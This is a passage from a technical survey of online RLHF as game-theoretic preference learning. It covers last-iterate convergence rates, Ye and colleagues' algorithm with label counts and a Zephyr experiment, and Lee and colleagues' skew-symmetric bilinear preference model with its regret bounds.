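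The rate also depends on what the learner observes. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* compares games in which players see only their own noisy payoffs with games in which they also see the opponent's action. With payoffs alone, the best possible rate is t^(−1/2) for the average but only t^(−1/4) for a last-iterate guarantee that holds with high probability. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.001 and about 0.03. When players also see the opponent's action, the last iterate can reach t^(−1/2) too. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) achieves this rate with the best possible dependence on the number of actions, up to logarithms, and notes that preference learning provides the extra information because the learner sees both responses in a comparison. These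 results apply to a fixed table of actions, so they don't cover generalisation across prompts.

### Ye and colleagues: one good policy among the iterates

Ye and colleagues assume that the true preference function is one of N known candidates, and that the learner can compute the regularised Nash policy for any of them. Their algorithm adapts Xiong and colleagues' main agent and enhancer to the game. In each round, the main agent plays the Nash policy for the candidate that best fits the labels, the enhancer again seeks the most uncertain comparison, and the learner collects m labels.

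The theorem takes T to be at least twice the eluder coefficient, a close relative of the eluder dimension. With

m = 18T log(2TN/δ)/ε²

labels per round, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the main agent's T policies has a one-sided gap of at most ε. If T = 20, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that means about 490,000 labels per round and 9.8 million in total.

The guarantee doesn't cover the last iterate or identify which iterate is good. The algorithm uses a validation set to choose its output, and this choice is harder in a game than under a scalar reward because a policy's gap depends on its strongest opponent. In the cycle, a policy that always answers X beats one that always answers Y 2/3 of the time, but loses just as often to one that always answers Z. Testing it only against Y wouldn't reveal this weakness, so the developer has to test each candidate against an opponent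 trained to beat it.

The experiment ran a practical version of the algorithm for three rounds, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. The resulting policy won 78% of comparisons with a model trained on a fixed dataset by IPO, a related preference-optimisation method. It scored 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the IPO model scored 9.4%. The same preference model supplied the training labels and judged the head-to-head comparisons. The online method also used more of those labels, because it ranked four responses per prompt while the offline methods compared two. The results support collecting preferences online, but part of the advantage may come from the extra feedback.

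### Lee and colleagues: logarithmic regret without a scalar reward

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a model that allows cycles but still shares information across responses:

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b)).

The unknown d × d matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score. With one feature per response, entries of log 2, −log 2 and 0 reproduce the cycle on the X, Y, Z prompt exactly. The model also includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards if one feature is constant.

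Their regret is the sum of the one-sided gaps of the main player's policies in the regularised game. A low sum means that most of the policies used were good, which low hindsight regret does not imply. It also bounds the gap of the policies' mixture, because the one-sided gap is convex.

The central result bounds the gap by the squared error in Θ, much like the bound for KL-regularised rewards. The proof has three steps:

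1. The learner plays the Nash policy for its estimate, so any opponent that beats it must benefit from an error in the estimate.
2. An opponent that copies the learner's policy gains nothing, since the errors cancel when a policy plays itself. To first order, an opponent's gain is therefore at most proportional to the estimation error times its distance from the learner's policy.
3. The penalty makes distance costly, so the best opponent can be at most order √(η · gap) away. The gap is then at most of order error × √(η · gap), which means that it is at most of order η × error².

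The argument works for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL.

In their version of greedy sampling, the main player uses the Nash policy for the maximum-likelihood estimate and the opponent uses a fixed exploration policy. The exploration policy must cover every feature direction, with a minimum coverage of C. With κ as before, regret is at most of order

min{ηκd⁴ log²(T/d)/C, d²√(κT/C) log(T/d)}.

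The first bound is polylogarithmic in T and linear in η, whereas Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences grows like e^(9η). The second bound doesn't depend on η, so it remains useful when the penalty is weak. With d = 3, C = 1/3, κ = 5, η = 10 and the unstated constant set to 1, the first bound is about 2 million after a million rounds, which is uninformative. After a billion rounds it is 4.7 million, or 0.005 per round. As in Wu and colleagues' version, this regret doesn't count the second response, which may stay poor.

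In the paper's second algorithm, both players use the exploration policy for T₀ rounds, then compute one Nash policy and use it for the rest of the run. With T₀ of order √T, regret is also of order √T, ignoring other factors. Since the policy doesn't change after exploration, the last iterate's gap is at most of order 1/√T. This result has no separate power of d, but it depends on 1/C², and C can't exceed 1/d.

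Both results depend heavily on the coverage assumption. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that standard iterative self-play, which relies on its changing policies to explore, can depend exponentially on 1/β. They add deliberate exploration to the training objective, and a version with extra computational subroutines achieves regret of order log T.
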